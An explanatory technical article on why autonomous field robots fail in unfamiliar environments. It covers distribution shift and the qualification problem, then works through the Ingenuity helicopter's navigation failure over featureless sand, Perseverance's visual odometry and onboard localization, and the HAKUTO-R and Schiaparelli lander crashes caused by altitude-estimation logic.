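# Reliability of autonomous robots in unfamiliar environments

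## What a field robot assumes about its surroundings

A field robot works outdoors, underwater or in space, in surroundings that nobody has prepared for it. Planetary rovers and landers are field robots, as are autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs), which have no pilot and no cable to a ship. Most factory robots are not. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig (1995) describe a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt. Its designers can assume that the lighting never changes, that only parts of a certain kind come past, and that the robot has two options, accept or reject. These assumptions hold because people control conditions in the factory, but nobody controls them on the seabed or a Martian slope.

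A design assumption is something that must be true of the robot or its surroundings for the software to work as intended. Engineers write some of these assumptions down, but many others stay implicit until the robot reaches a place where they are false.

### The control loop

Robot software runs in a loop. It reads the robot's cameras, sonar or wheel counters and uses the readings to compute a state estimate, a running calculation of the robot's position, speed, altitude and attitude (its tilt and heading). It then decides what to do, acts, checks whether the action had the intended result, and starts again. Authors divide the loop differently. *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* (Paudel, 2022) divides it into perception, planning and control, while *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Space Robot Operations* (2026) uses four parts, from understanding the task to physical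 action.

A robot vacuum cleaner relies on assumptions about its surroundings at every step. A downward-facing infrared sensor stops it at the top of the stairs. This works if floors reflect infrared light and drops do not, but a black rug may reflect so little that it registers as a drop. The robot estimates its position by counting wheel turns, which works as long as the wheels grip. On deep carpet they slip, so some of their turning produces no forward motion and the estimated position gets ahead of the actual one. The robot plans its route from a map stored on an earlier run, which is wrong if the sofa has moved since. Its suction picks up dry dust but not spilled syrup. Finally, the robot checks its work by comparing the path it has covered with the map, but it estimates that path from the same wheel count. If the wheels have slipped enough, it can report that the room is clean after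 missing a strip along the wall.

A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* makes this dependence exact with a toy vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. Its program sucks if the current square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. The robot earns one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps. No other program has a higher expected score, provided that the designer knows the layout in advance, clean squares stay clean, sucking and moving always work, and the robot correctly perceives its location and whether there is dirt there. But if the robot loses a point for each move, the same program lowers its score by moving back and forth forever between two clean squares, and if the layout is unknown, it never explores.

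### Built-in knowledge and learned control

A robot's behaviour can come from pre-programmed knowledge or a learned controller, and many designs use both. Pre-programmed knowledge consists of the maps, models, thresholds and rules that engineers put into the robot before deployment. A learned controller, also called a policy, is software that engineers train, on data or in simulation, to map sensor readings to actions. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a delivery drone with a household robot arm. The drone has separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and low-level control, each passing its results to the next, while the arm uses one network to turn observations directly into actions. Engineers can inspect what the drone's modules pass to each other, which they can't do with the arm's single network.

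In their 1995 text, Russell and Norvig say that an agent lacks autonomy if its actions rest completely on built-in knowledge, so that it "need pay no attention to its percepts", meaning its sensor input. They imagine a clock whose maker foresaw that the owner would fly to Australia and built in a six-hour correction for the right moment. The clock would show the correct time, but the intelligence would seem to belong to its designer. As a warning, they describe the dung beetle, which plugs its nest with a ball of dung. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still continues to the nest and goes through the motions of plugging it.

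In a footnote, the two authors observe that "autonomous" has also come to mean something weaker, roughly "not under the immediate control of a human". The difference matters for field robots because a rover with no one at the controls is autonomous in the weak sense but may have little more autonomy than the beetle in the strong sense. Engineers can't simply leave out the built-in knowledge, since a robot with no experience and no help from its designer would have to act at random.

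Learned control relies on assumptions about a robot's surroundings because its behaviour comes from the experience in its training data. According to Paudel, the central assumption of all learning methods is that the training data and the data met in use come from the same distribution. When engineers freeze a policy before launch, their design assumption is contained in their choice of training data, where it is harder to identify than in a line of code.

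### The qualification problem

Engineers cannot write out every assumption for a robot to test before it acts, because no one can list every condition that an action needs in order to succeed. This is the qualification problem. The computer scientist John McCarthy illustrated it in *Circumscription* (1980) with the example of crossing a river by rowboat. The boat needs a full set of oars and rowlocks, none of them broken and each oar matching its rowlock. Adding more conditions makes the rule "almost impossible to apply", and anyone can still think of another.

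McCarthy's remedy was to let a program jump to a conclusion. The program may assume that the boat will cross the river unless something prevents it, and then conjecture that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. He wrote a rule of the same form for a machine that stacks blocks. After the machine moves x onto y, x is on y unless something prevents it, such as x not being a block, having something on top of it, or being too heavy. Much robot software works this way, whether or not anyone has written its assumptions in formal logic. A rover's planner, for example, assumes that a metre of commanded wheel travel will move the rover about a metre unless a reading indicates otherwise.

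As McCarthy's paper shows, the conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account, and one new fact, such as a leak, overturns it. McCarthy also considered the objection, still made today, that a program could avoid this problem by giving each obstacle a small probability. He replied that people settle on the normal case before they think of the strange ones, so they usually never lay out the possibilities to which they would have to assign probabilities. That reply is somewhat dated, since robots now routinely use probabilistic estimates of position and terrain, but it still holds for an obstacle that nobody put into the model. Engineers can estimate how often a known motor fails, but not how often a robot will meet a kind of ground that none of them imagined.

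### Distribution shift

Statistics offers a more exact way to describe an assumption that has stopped holding. Let x be what a piece of robot software receives and y the correct answer to it. Sinha and colleagues describe a model that engineers fit to samples from one joint distribution and then use on samples from another. A distribution shift is the case in which the two differ:

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y)

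Hand-written software has no training set, but its engineers chose their thresholds with some range of conditions in mind, and that range, P_design, takes the place of P_train. The comparison is then less precise, because nobody can draw samples from an engineer's expectations. Roboticists call an input or situation unlike those in the training data out-of-distribution (OOD), though Sinha and colleagues point out that the field has not agreed on how different it must be.

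A robot also changes what it will see next by acting, so a description in terms of x and y leaves something out. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start instead from a single turn of the loop. The world is in state s, the robot receives observation o, takes action a, the world moves to state s′, and a reward r scores the result. The probability of the whole turn splits into five factors:

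p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

A shift means that at least one of the mechanisms behind these factors has changed. Two of them matter most for field robots. If p(o | s) changes, the same scene produces different sensor readings. If p(s′ | s, a) changes, the same action in the same place has a different effect. Sinha and colleagues' drone can suffer from either kind of trouble. Its vision model may have learned from daytime images and then have to work at night, when a landing pad is still a landing pad but looks different. Or its actuators may slowly wear out, so that a command which used to produce a certain thrust now produces less, and the drone's learned model of its own motion becomes dangerously wrong. (Whether darkness changes p(o | s) or p(s) depends on whether one counts the lighting as part of the state. For the vision model the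 result is the same.)

The two cases also differ in timing. Night flying is a mismatch between training and deployment, while wear sets in during the mission. Wibowo and colleagues reserve the term OOD for the first and call the second non-stationarity. They also exclude changes that follow a fixed rule. For example, if obstacles move one cell at every step, the scene keeps changing, but a shift occurs only when they start moving two cells at a time or at random.

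A shift can also be undetectable from the robot's inputs alone. In an example from the same paper, a robot starts on the left of a room 70% of the time and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, and someone has mirrored the camera, so the images show "left" 70% of the time in both periods. A runtime monitor (software that watches the robot and raises an alarm) could not detect this change from the images alone, though the robot's mirrored movements could reveal it once the robot acts. Sinha and colleagues also note that, even without a shift, a model may do badly on rare inputs because its finite training set held too few of them.

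A controller's success against one kind of shift is weak evidence that it will handle another. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 learning methods designed for robustness under 273 combinations of disturbances, including altered observations, altered dynamics and delays in the control loop. On average these methods beat the standard ones, but both groups got markedly worse as the disturbances grew, and the kind of shift a method was built for did not reliably predict where it did well. Calling a controller "robust" therefore means little without saying which factor changed and by how much. How long the robot has to run also matters, because a learned controller's mistakes can carry it into situations even further from its training.

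### Faults and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes the cause, the symptom and the outcome, all of which everyday speech calls "failure". A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or presumed cause of the error. A fault can lie dormant for years and becomes active when it produces an error. The vacuum cleaner's assumption that its wheels grip is a fault that is dormant on a wooden floor and active on deep carpet. The resulting wrong position estimate is the error, and the missed strip along the wall is the failure.

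Under this scheme, a field robot can fail while fully meeting its specification, because the specification did not adequately describe what the robot was for. A fault outside the robot, such as unexpected terrain, does harm only through a vulnerability inside it, so "the ground was too soft" is at best a partial explanation of a failure.

Two broader terms are useful for counting failures in the field. A failure event is any departure from the plan during a mission, even if the robot or its operators correct it. A mission failure is a mission that is aborted or ends without reaching its main goal. Debriefs on the deep-sea AUV Sentry from UNOLS (2026), a consortium of American oceanographic laboratories, list failure events that include four failures of drop weights (ballast that the vehicle releases) and three of the servos that move its fins. They separately record four lost dives, one because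 of the Doppler velocity log (a sonar that measures speed over the bottom) and three because of the multibeam mapping sonar. The lost dives are four mission failures if each dive is treated as a mission, but there may be none if the whole cruise is the mission.

### Why remote deployments are harder

At a remote site, people have fewer ways to keep a failure event from becoming a mission failure. The simplest reason is signal delay, which *Mining beyond Earth with Space Robots* (2026) puts at about 1.3 seconds one way to the Moon and 4 to 24 minutes to Mars. If a Mars rover starts to slide, a command to stop reaches it 8 to 48 minutes later, even if the operator reacts as soon as the signal arrives. Collision avoidance and the response to contact therefore need feedback processed on the robot itself, as *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) concludes. People can still supervise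 whole tasks. In the SUPVIS Justin experiment, astronauts on the International Space Station assigned tasks to a robot on the ground, which planned and carried out the steps locally.

Sometimes the link fails completely. AUVs communicate by sound, and Nautilus Live (2024), the website of an ocean exploration ship, reports that acoustic communication degrades with depth. On one deep dive, the team could still track the AUV Sentry's position but stopped receiving its text updates. They traced the fault to the depth, changed the settings of the acoustic positioning system, and avoided the problem on the next dives.

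A field robot usually cannot be repaired while it is deployed. Avižienis and colleagues define maintenance by the involvement of an outside agent, and give as examples a repairman, test equipment and the remote reloading of software. Only remote reloading is possible for a rover on Mars, and only while its communications link works. An autonomous underwater vehicle at depth has to return to its ship before it can be maintained.

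The remaining difficulty is testing, because engineers can calculate much of a spacecraft's flight in advance but find its contact with the ground harder to predict. Issa Nesnas of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory drew on two decades of Mars surface operations in *Autonomy for Space Exploration*, a talk hosted by UC Santa Cruz. He said that operators become much worse at predicting the outcome of their plans once a robot physically touches a planetary body, and he blamed limited knowledge, the complexity of the interaction and the limits of the models. This helps to explain why, as Nesnas, Fesq and Volpe report, Mars exploration has continued to rely heavily on people on Earth for its daily operations.

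Kim and Kim (2026), in *Simulation for Planetary Robotic Perception and Autonomy*, describe realistic field tests as expensive, limited and often unrepeatable, so much of the testing happens in simulation. Of the 24 simulation projects they surveyed, all published since 2020, none explicitly modelled the limits of communication or onboard computing, and three explicitly modelled energy limits. The closest any came to modelling communication limits was displaying when a line of sight exists. The survey left out internal tools, so a space agency may well have better simulators. But a controller that has practised only in the published ones has practised under few of the constraints that make remote work hard.

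## Camera-based navigation over featureless ground

Mars has no satellite navigation and no strong magnetic field, so a robot there has to estimate its state from its own sensors. Wheel rotation counts become inaccurate when the wheels slip, and a helicopter can't use them at all. An inertial measurement unit (IMU), a set of small accelerometers and gyroscopes, measures changes in motion, but the software has to add these measurements up, so their errors accumulate. Visual odometry limits this error by tracking features from one camera image to the next to estimate the robot's motion. Its design assumes that the ground has enough visible texture to track. In 2024, this assumption failed for both of NASA's robots in Jezero Crater, cutting short two drives by the rover Perseverance and probably ending the flights of the helicopter Ingenuity.

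### How visual odometry works

*Flight Control System for NASA's Mars Helicopter*, by Grip, Lam and colleagues, describes Ingenuity's camera-based navigation as it stood shortly before the helicopter's final assembly. A downward-facing camera takes 30 greyscale images a second. The software searches a reference image for corners, which are pixels that contrast strongly with an arc of the pixels around them. It divides the image into nine tiles and keeps the 28 highest-contrast corners in each, which gives at most 252 features spread over the whole view.

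The software then has to find the same features in the next images. It takes a small square patch around each corner, 11 pixels on a side according to Delaune (2021), in *Vision-Based Navigation for Mars Helicopters*, and searches for the shift d that makes the patch W from the first image, I₁, differ least in brightness from the second image, I₂:

E(d) = Σ [I₂(x + d) − I₁(x)]², summed over all pixels x in W

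The search follows the brightness gradient, so it succeeds only if it starts close to the right answer. Gyroscope readings improve the starting guess by accounting for the helicopter's rotation. Running the search first on scaled-down copies of the image allows it to handle larger shifts.

Some of the resulting matches are wrong. The software removes them with RANSAC (random sample consensus), which computes a motion from a few randomly chosen matches, counts how many of the others fit that motion, and repeats this many times. It keeps the largest group of matches that fit the same motion and discards the rest. Ingenuity's version also requires the features to lie on one plane. This removes points on tall rocks and, according to Delaune's slides, points on the helicopter's moving shadow.

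What remains is to solve for the motion. Let Xᵢ be the position of feature i in three dimensions, uᵢ the pixel where the tracker found it, and π the camera model, which converts a point in space into a pixel. If the camera's motion consists of a rotation R and a translation t, the best estimate minimises the reprojection error, the distance in pixels between where the features should appear and where they do appear:

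(R, t) = arg min Σᵢ ‖uᵢ − π(R Xᵢ + t)‖²

A single camera can't determine a feature's 3D position, Xᵢ, by itself because it can't observe scale, as *Towards Robust Monocular Visual Odometry for Flying Robots on Planetary Missions* (2021) points out. A short movement close to the ground produces the same images as a long one higher up. A stereo pair solves this by measuring distance. Ingenuity instead has one camera and a laser rangefinder, and its software assumes that every feature lies on a ground plane of known slope. It locates each feature by extending a line from the camera through the feature's pixel until the line meets that plane.

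In flight, the software uses a Kalman filter, a standard method of combining uncertain measurements, instead of minimising the sum from scratch for each image. The filter predicts from IMU data where each feature should appear, then uses the difference between the predicted and measured pixel positions to correct the estimates of position, velocity and attitude.

### Why bland or repetitive ground is a problem

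The tracking step shows what goes wrong over sand. For a small shift, minimising E(d) comes down to solving a pair of linear equations:

G d = Σ ∇I (I₁ − I₂), where G = Σ ∇I ∇Iᵀ

Here ∇I is the brightness gradient, and G is a two-by-two matrix that summarizes how much brightness varies across the patch and in which directions. The equations have a reliable solution only if brightness varies in two directions. On smooth sand it hardly varies, so G is close to zero and camera noise determines the solution. At the straight crest of a sand ripple, brightness varies across the crest but not along it. The patch can slide along the crest without changing E(d), so motion in that direction is undetermined.

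Repetitive ground causes a different error. If the ripples are evenly spaced, a patch matches the next ripple almost as well as its own, and the tracker may report a shift that is wrong by exactly one spacing. RANSAC is little help if many features are mismatched in the same way, because it tests whether matches agree with each other, and these wrong matches do agree.

Engineers knew about the problem long before Ingenuity flew. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) describes how visual odometry failed on sol (Martian day) 235 of the Mars Exploration Rover mission, when the camera's view contained too few useful features. Operators on Earth have since avoided such failures by pointing the rover's camera mast at textured ground. A helicopter can't do the same if its camera is fixed to point straight down.

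### Ingenuity's final flights

Engineers designed Ingenuity for up to five test flights in 30 days over pebbly, nearly flat ground. Grip and colleagues planned for variations in ground height of about 10% of the flight height. While the helicopter was on its way to Mars, Brockers, Delaune and colleagues wrote in a project summary, *Advanced Navigation for Future Mars Rotorcraft*, that it "can only fly over benign, flat and level terrain".

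The Mars helicopter Ingenuity made 72 flights in almost three years, many of them outside its design limits. By December 2021, according to Delaune, it had flown at 12 metres instead of 5, covered 625 metres in one flight instead of 300, and stayed up for 170 seconds instead of 90. Flight 9 crossed an ancient lake bed with sharp slopes and ended with a position error of 38.5 metres, but the velocity estimates stayed accurate enough for smooth flight. When Grip and colleagues pushed the system beyond its normal limits in tests on Earth, it also lost accuracy mainly in horizontal position, which matters less for stability than velocity does. All 247 flights they simulated with randomly varied terrain and texture met the landing limits.

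All this was good evidence that the helicopter could tolerate slopes, height and distance, but much weaker evidence that it could handle ground with almost nothing to track, which it met near the end of its mission. Flight 70, on 22 December 2023, crossed the widest stretch of sandy, relatively featureless ground Ingenuity had flown over, according to *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024) from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built the helicopter. At a briefing in December 2024, reported by SpaceNews, team lead Travis Brown said the navigation system was "starting to struggle" on that flight, though still within past experience. On Flight 71, navigation trouble triggered an emergency landing. Ingenuity touched down with a sideways speed of about 2.5 metres per second, five times its design limit, then bounced and ploughed through the sand, apparently without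 damage.

Ingenuity's Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop to check the helicopter's systems and photograph the area. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) gives the timeline. The helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered and took pictures. It began its descent 19 seconds after take-off, and at around 20 seconds its navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating. The team restored contact the next day, and images that arrived six days after the flight showed severe damage to the rotor blades.

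Twelve seconds without good camera data is long enough for a small tilt error to cause a large velocity error. Gravity on Mars is about 3.7 m/s², so if the estimated tilt is wrong by two thirds of a degree, the software counts about 0.04 m/s² of gravity as sideways acceleration. After twelve seconds the velocity estimate is off by about 0.5 m/s, which is the whole landing allowance. This calculation is only an illustration, because the camera may still have supplied some corrections, good or bad, during the actual flight. By design, the software also did not use the camera in the last metre of the descent, as a precaution against dust, so it could not correct a velocity error there.

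In the scenario JPL considers most likely, Ingenuity hit the slope of a sand ripple while moving sideways at high speed, and the impact made it pitch and roll. Håvard Grip, its first pilot, told CBS News that the slope was probably the steepest of any landing (*Lessons learned from Ingenuity Mars helicopter will play into designs*). The stiff rotor had to tilt with the body almost at once, which bent the fast-spinning blades beyond their design limits. All four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The damaged rotor then vibrated so violently that the rest of one blade tore off at the root, and the rotor's demand for power cut off communications.

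The investigators are more certain of some parts of this account than others. The flight data show directly that the navigation system ran short of features. The investigators inferred the high sideways speed from marks in the sand, which resemble those from Flight 71, and JPL has given no figure for it. They are even less certain how the blades broke. The team first suspected that the blades had struck the ground, but dropped the idea because all four had broken at a similar point, which suggests similar bending loads. Grip said at the briefing that fatigue or unnoticed damage from Flight 71 could have contributed, and that the blades may even have broken just before touchdown. In JPL's account he says that "multiple scenarios are viable with the available data". JPL announced in December 2024 that a full technical report would appear within weeks. No public copy seems to have followed,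 so outsiders cannot easily check the evidence for the preferred scenario.

### Why a rover can stop and a helicopter can't

Perseverance met similar ground ten months later, on the climb to Lookout Hill at the crater rim. Maimone, Verma and colleagues report in *Roving on the Edge* that a 75-metre stretch was so bland that visual odometry regularly failed to find and track features. The rover crossed it in three drives, on sols 1339, 1342 and 1347 (25 November to 3 December 2024). The first two drives ended in faults. On sol 1342 the rover covered 50 metres before it stopped, and visual odometry failed 21 times. Operators switched off the standard protection against such failures for the third drive, and the failures continued for another 26 metres until the rover reached ground with more texture.

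The bland stretch produced 34 visual odometry failures, 42% of all those in Perseverance's mission up to 11 December 2025, in less than 0.2% of the distance driven. Per metre, the failure rate there was about 400 times the rate elsewhere. These figures imply about 81 failures over the mission's 42.3 km, an average of one every 520 metres. Visual odometry succeeded 99.83% of the time over the whole mission. That average is accurate for the ground Perseverance happened to cross, but it is a poor guide to how the method will do on the next patch of smooth sand.

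None of these failures damaged the rover, because a rover that loses its motion estimate can stop. Once it is still on firm ground, its speed is zero even if the camera can't confirm it, and its position error stops growing. It can then wait for people on Earth to look at the images. A helicopter can't safely stop and wait in the air. Grip and colleagues explain that Ingenuity, like almost all helicopters, is unstable without constant control, and its flight computer runs the control loop 500 times a second. Even to hover, a helicopter has to know its speed so that it can hold it at zero, and the battery limits how long it can stay up.

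Ingenuity had no true safe mode, so it responded to any serious anomaly by landing where it was, even if the ground there was worse than at the planned site. But a safe landing requires a good estimate of sideways speed, which the helicopter lacked over featureless ground. If the navigation computer failed completely, a backup estimator combined data from the IMU and the laser rangefinder. The laser could correct the estimates of height and vertical speed, but nothing corrected the estimate of sideways speed.

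Newer designs remove some of Ingenuity's assumptions. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) concerns navigation for a proposed Mars Science Helicopter, which would explore cliffs, craters and steep slopes and so can't rely on a flat-ground model. An earlier method that Delaune presented for the same helicopter divides the ground into small triangles between neighbouring features and assumes only that each triangle is flat. This should help on slopes, but it still needs features to form the triangles' corners, so it would not by itself have solved the problem on Flight 72.

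### Drift and how a map removes it

Even when visual odometry works, it measures only movement since an earlier image. The robot's position is the sum of all these movements:

p_N = p₀ + Σₖ R(ψₖ) dₖ

Here dₖ is the movement at step k measured from the robot, and R(ψₖ) rotates it by the estimated heading ψₖ. Small errors in dₖ accumulate, and an error in heading turns every later step to the same side. This growing error is called drift. On Ingenuity's Flight 9, almost all of the 38.5 metres of error was sideways, which Delaune attributes to heading. Georgakis, Pisanti and colleagues (2025) report in *A Map-based Localization System for Ingenuity using Deep Image Matching* that Ingenuity's drift over the whole mission ranged from 2 to 12% of the distance flown, depending on the terrain.

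Perseverance's software tracks how large its position error might be. In *Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover*, Verma, Nash and colleagues describe a 655.8-metre drive over sols 717 to 719, during which the uncertainty grew from zero to 32.92 metres, or 5% of the distance. Planners mark dangerous areas on an orbital map as keep-out zones, and the software enlarges these zones as the uncertainty grows. Eventually two zones may close off a gap that the rover could have driven through, which ends the drive early. People on Earth then have to match the rover's latest panorama to the map and send the rover its position, which can take a day or more.

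Matching images to an orbital map removes drift because it measures the robot's position directly, without reference to earlier movements. JPL calls this global localization, and *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* (Nash, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Perseverance does it. The rover stops and takes a panorama, typically five overlapping stereo pairs. The software computes the distance to points in each pair and projects them into an overhead view, with one layer for brightness and one for height. It then slides this view over the orbital map within 30 metres of the estimated position and picks the position where the two layers together fit best. A separate measurement of the Sun's position has already corrected the heading, so the search only covers shifts in two directions. In a test on 264 panoramas from earlier in the mission, the method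 was accurate to 0.36 metres, and 99% of its results were within 0.93 metres of the positions that human specialists had found.

A panorama covers far more ground than the small patches used in visual odometry, and the match also uses the shape of the terrain. This may be why the first successful localization in regular operations worked at a site that JPL's *Mars Global Localization Pinpoints Perseverance's Location* calls "relatively featureless". One site is weak evidence, though, and Georgakis and colleagues warn that methods of this type still perform poorly where texture is lacking. For Ingenuity's images, they tried a neural network that uses context from the whole image. Such networks have usually been trained on scenes of human-built places, which differ from Mars, so the researchers trained theirs further on rendered Martian terrain and a small number of real flight images. The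 network placed 89.4% of images within 5 metres of the true position and 99.8% within 10 metres.

Neither method replaces visual odometry. A corrected position would not have helped Ingenuity on Flight 72, when the helicopter needed a measurement of its sideways speed within seconds. Perseverance's software takes minutes to find a position, and the rover has to be standing still.

### The February 2026 runs and the faulty memory

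Perseverance's main computer is too slow to do this matching quickly, so the team moved the work to a processor in the rover's Helicopter Base Station, which had relayed messages to and from Ingenuity. The processor is a commercial smartphone chip more than 20 times faster than the main computer, but neither it nor its memory is protected against radiation. During a trial on sol 1398, in January 2025, two runs on the same images gave positions that differed by one millimetre. The difference was far too small to matter for driving, but the software rejected both results because they should have been identical.

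The cause was weak memory bits. Nash and colleagues explain that this kind of memory stores a 1 as an electric charge that slowly leaks away, so the chip normally renews the charge about every 64 milliseconds. Radiation damage speeds up the leak, and some cells lose their charge before the chip renews it, which turns a 1 into a 0. Maimone and colleagues count at least 46 such bits in 2 gigabytes of memory, while JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) reports about 25 in 1 gigabyte. The team wrote software that stops the localization program from using memory blocks with known weak bits. In two trials in November 2025, repeated runs showed no corruption.

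The team also relaxed the rule for accepting a result, which at first required two runs to agree exactly. The runs' positions and uncertainty estimates may now differ, nominally by up to 10 centimetres, because new weak bits could appear at any time and a discrepancy of a millimetre is harmless.

On 2 February 2026 (sol 1762), Perseverance used the complete system for the first time in regular operations, after an autonomous drive of 159 metres. The first attempt failed early because of a memory checksum error. The next two finished with identical results, and the rover adopted the new position. On 16 February the rover needed only two runs, which also gave identical results. Maimone and colleagues say that the 2 February use was also the first time a NASA Mars rover had used a processor without radiation hardening in an onboard safety assessment.

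Repeating the calculation guards against random memory errors, but not against a wrong match. If the panorama fits two places on the map almost equally well, both runs can select the same wrong one. To catch such cases, the software also applies a threshold to two measures of confidence in the match and rejects any correction that would move the estimated position too far.

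## Landing software that misreads its altitude

Ingenuity most likely crashed because its camera stopped supplying usable measurements, but the European Mars lander Schiaparelli in 2016 and the Japanese Moon lander HAKUTO-R Mission 1 in 2023 crashed even though their altimeters were measuring the distance to the ground correctly. Each was still kilometres above the ground when its software computed an altitude of zero or less. The errors arose when the software compared or combined the altimeter readings with other estimates.

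### How a filter rejects a reading

Between altimeter readings, a lander's software predicts its altitude from IMU data. The prediction drifts, so a Kalman filter, the method Ingenuity also used, corrects it with each new reading. Carpenter and D'Souza (2025), in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook, give the equations for a full state estimate. For altitude alone they reduce to:

h⁺ = h⁻ + K (z − h⁻), where K = P / (P + R)

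Here h⁻ is the predicted altitude, z the altimeter reading and h⁺ the corrected estimate. P is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the error in the prediction, and R is the variance of the error in the reading. If the prediction is much less certain than the reading, K is close to 1 and the corrected estimate is close to the reading.

This makes the filter vulnerable to a faulty altimeter, since one false reading could shift the estimate by kilometres. Many filters therefore test each reading before they use it. The difference between reading and prediction has an expected variance of P + R, so the filter computes

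(z − h⁻)² / (P + R)

and discards the reading if the result is above a threshold. A threshold of 9 corresponds to three standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the engineers have set P and R correctly, only about one good reading in 370 fails the test.

Suppose a lander predicts an altitude of 7,000 metres with a standard deviation of 100 metres, and its laser altimeter has a standard deviation of 10 metres. The sum of the two variances, P + R, is 10,000 + 100 = 10,100. If the altimeter reads 7,050 metres, the squared difference divided by P + R is 2,500 / 10,100, or about 0.25, and the filter accepts the reading. If the lander then crosses the rim of a crater and the ground drops by 3 kilometres, the altimeter correctly reads 10,000 metres. The result is 9,000,000 / 10,100, or about 891, which is 99 times the threshold of 9, so the filter discards the reading.

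The arithmetic is right, but P and R cover only errors in the predicted motion and in the sensor, not changes in the height of the ground. If the engineers had expected rough terrain and set the standard deviation of the prediction to 1,000 metres, the same reading would have produced a test value of just under 9 and passed. K would then have been almost exactly 1, and the estimate would have moved to within a metre of the correct altitude. However, with such a wide limit, a reading from a broken altimeter that was wrong by 2.9 kilometres would also pass.

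When the filter rejects a reading, it is also likely to reject the next one, because its estimate stays wrong and P grows only as fast as the engineers' model of IMU error allows. In *Navigation Doppler Lidar Performance Assessment and Trajectory Reconstruction*, Karlgaard, Lugo and colleagues list an accelerometer bias for a 2024 Moon lander of 0.003 times Earth gravity at three standard deviations, or 0.001 at one. If that were the only source of growing uncertainty, the filter in the example would need about seven and a half minutes to accept the new readings.

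Kalman filters are still a reasonable choice. According to *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020), NASA has flown the extended Kalman filter on dozens of Gemini and Apollo missions, well over a hundred Space Shuttle missions and numerous robotic missions without ever attributing a failure to it. The bulletin advises designers to keep the variance accurate, partly so that the filter discards the measurements it should.

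### HAKUTO-R Mission 1

The Tokyo company ispace tried to land its first spacecraft in the Moon's Atlas Crater on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. The descent began at an altitude of about 100 kilometres and went as planned for roughly an hour. SpaceNews reports that the altitude computed from the inertial measurement unit (IMU) had come to match the laser range finder's readings. Then the lander crossed the crater's rim, and the measured altitude rose by about 3 kilometres.

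According to ispace (2023), the software classified the discrepancy as a sensor fault and ignored the sensor's altitude data from then on. Ryo Ujiie, the company's chief technology officer, said the rejection function was included "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". The announcement says only that the function rejects altitude measurements far from the lander's own estimate, so the numbers in the example above illustrate the principle rather than reconstruct the flight.

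The lander finished braking and reached a vertical position, descending at less than 1 metre per second. Its estimated altitude was zero, but its true altitude was about 5 kilometres. It continued down at that speed until it ran out of fuel and fell. SpaceNews gives an impact speed of more than 100 metres per second, which fits a 5-kilometre fall in lunar gravity (about 127 metres per second from rest). The rim accounts for 3 kilometres of the 5-kilometre error. The company's announcement doesn't explain the rest, though IMU drift after the software cut off the altimeter may have contributed.

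ispace had originally planned to land in Lacus Somniorum, a basalt plain with few craters. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, writes that the company selected that site two months before the critical design review of February 2021, tested extensively for it, and settled on the final target only a month before the launch in December 2022. Ujiie said the company moved the site "to maximize the benefit of the mission" for itself and its customers.

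The simulations used real terrain data, according to Mehta, but the scenarios developed for the plain did not prepare the software for Atlas. ispace concluded that the simulations had not adequately included the lunar environment along the navigation route. The route matters even when the landing site is flat, because a lander must cross a crater's wall before it can land on the smooth floor inside. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the design assumption about the ground was a dormant fault. It would probably have stayed dormant over Lacus Somniorum, but the change of site activated it. Draper, an American engineering company, had developed the software, but Ujiie accepted the blame on ispace's behalf because ispace had set the requirements that led to the problem.

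### Schiaparelli

Schiaparelli was a 577-kilogram test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars to prepare for a later rover mission. It reached the planet on 19 October 2016. This account follows *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of the inquiry board's findings.

The lander opened its parachute at about twice the speed of sound, and the inflating canopy made it swing about 2.5 times a second. The rotation briefly exceeded the range of the inertial measurement unit, which raised a saturation flag. While the flag was up, for about one second according to RocketSTEM, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate. The lander was actually swinging back and forth, so most of its rotation cancelled out, but the software added up a turn in one direction. Its attitude estimate was then wrong by about 165 degrees, as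 if the lander were hanging nearly upside down.

The swinging soon died away, and the error did no harm until the radar altimeter came on almost a minute after the parachute opened. A radar of this kind measures the distance ρ along the axis of the lander, and the software converts it to altitude using the estimated tilt θ:

h = ρ cos θ

If a lander is hanging straight down, cos θ is 1 and the altitude equals the radar distance. If θ is 165 degrees, cos θ is −0.97, so a radar distance of 3.7 kilometres gives a calculated altitude of about −3.6 kilometres.

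The software did detect an inconsistency between the radar data and the IMU estimates, which lasted more than five seconds. The designers had expected such an inconsistency only if the radar was faulty. Since the lander couldn't land without its radar, they had programmed the software to use the radar data anyway after five seconds, without checking whether the attitude estimate was wrong.

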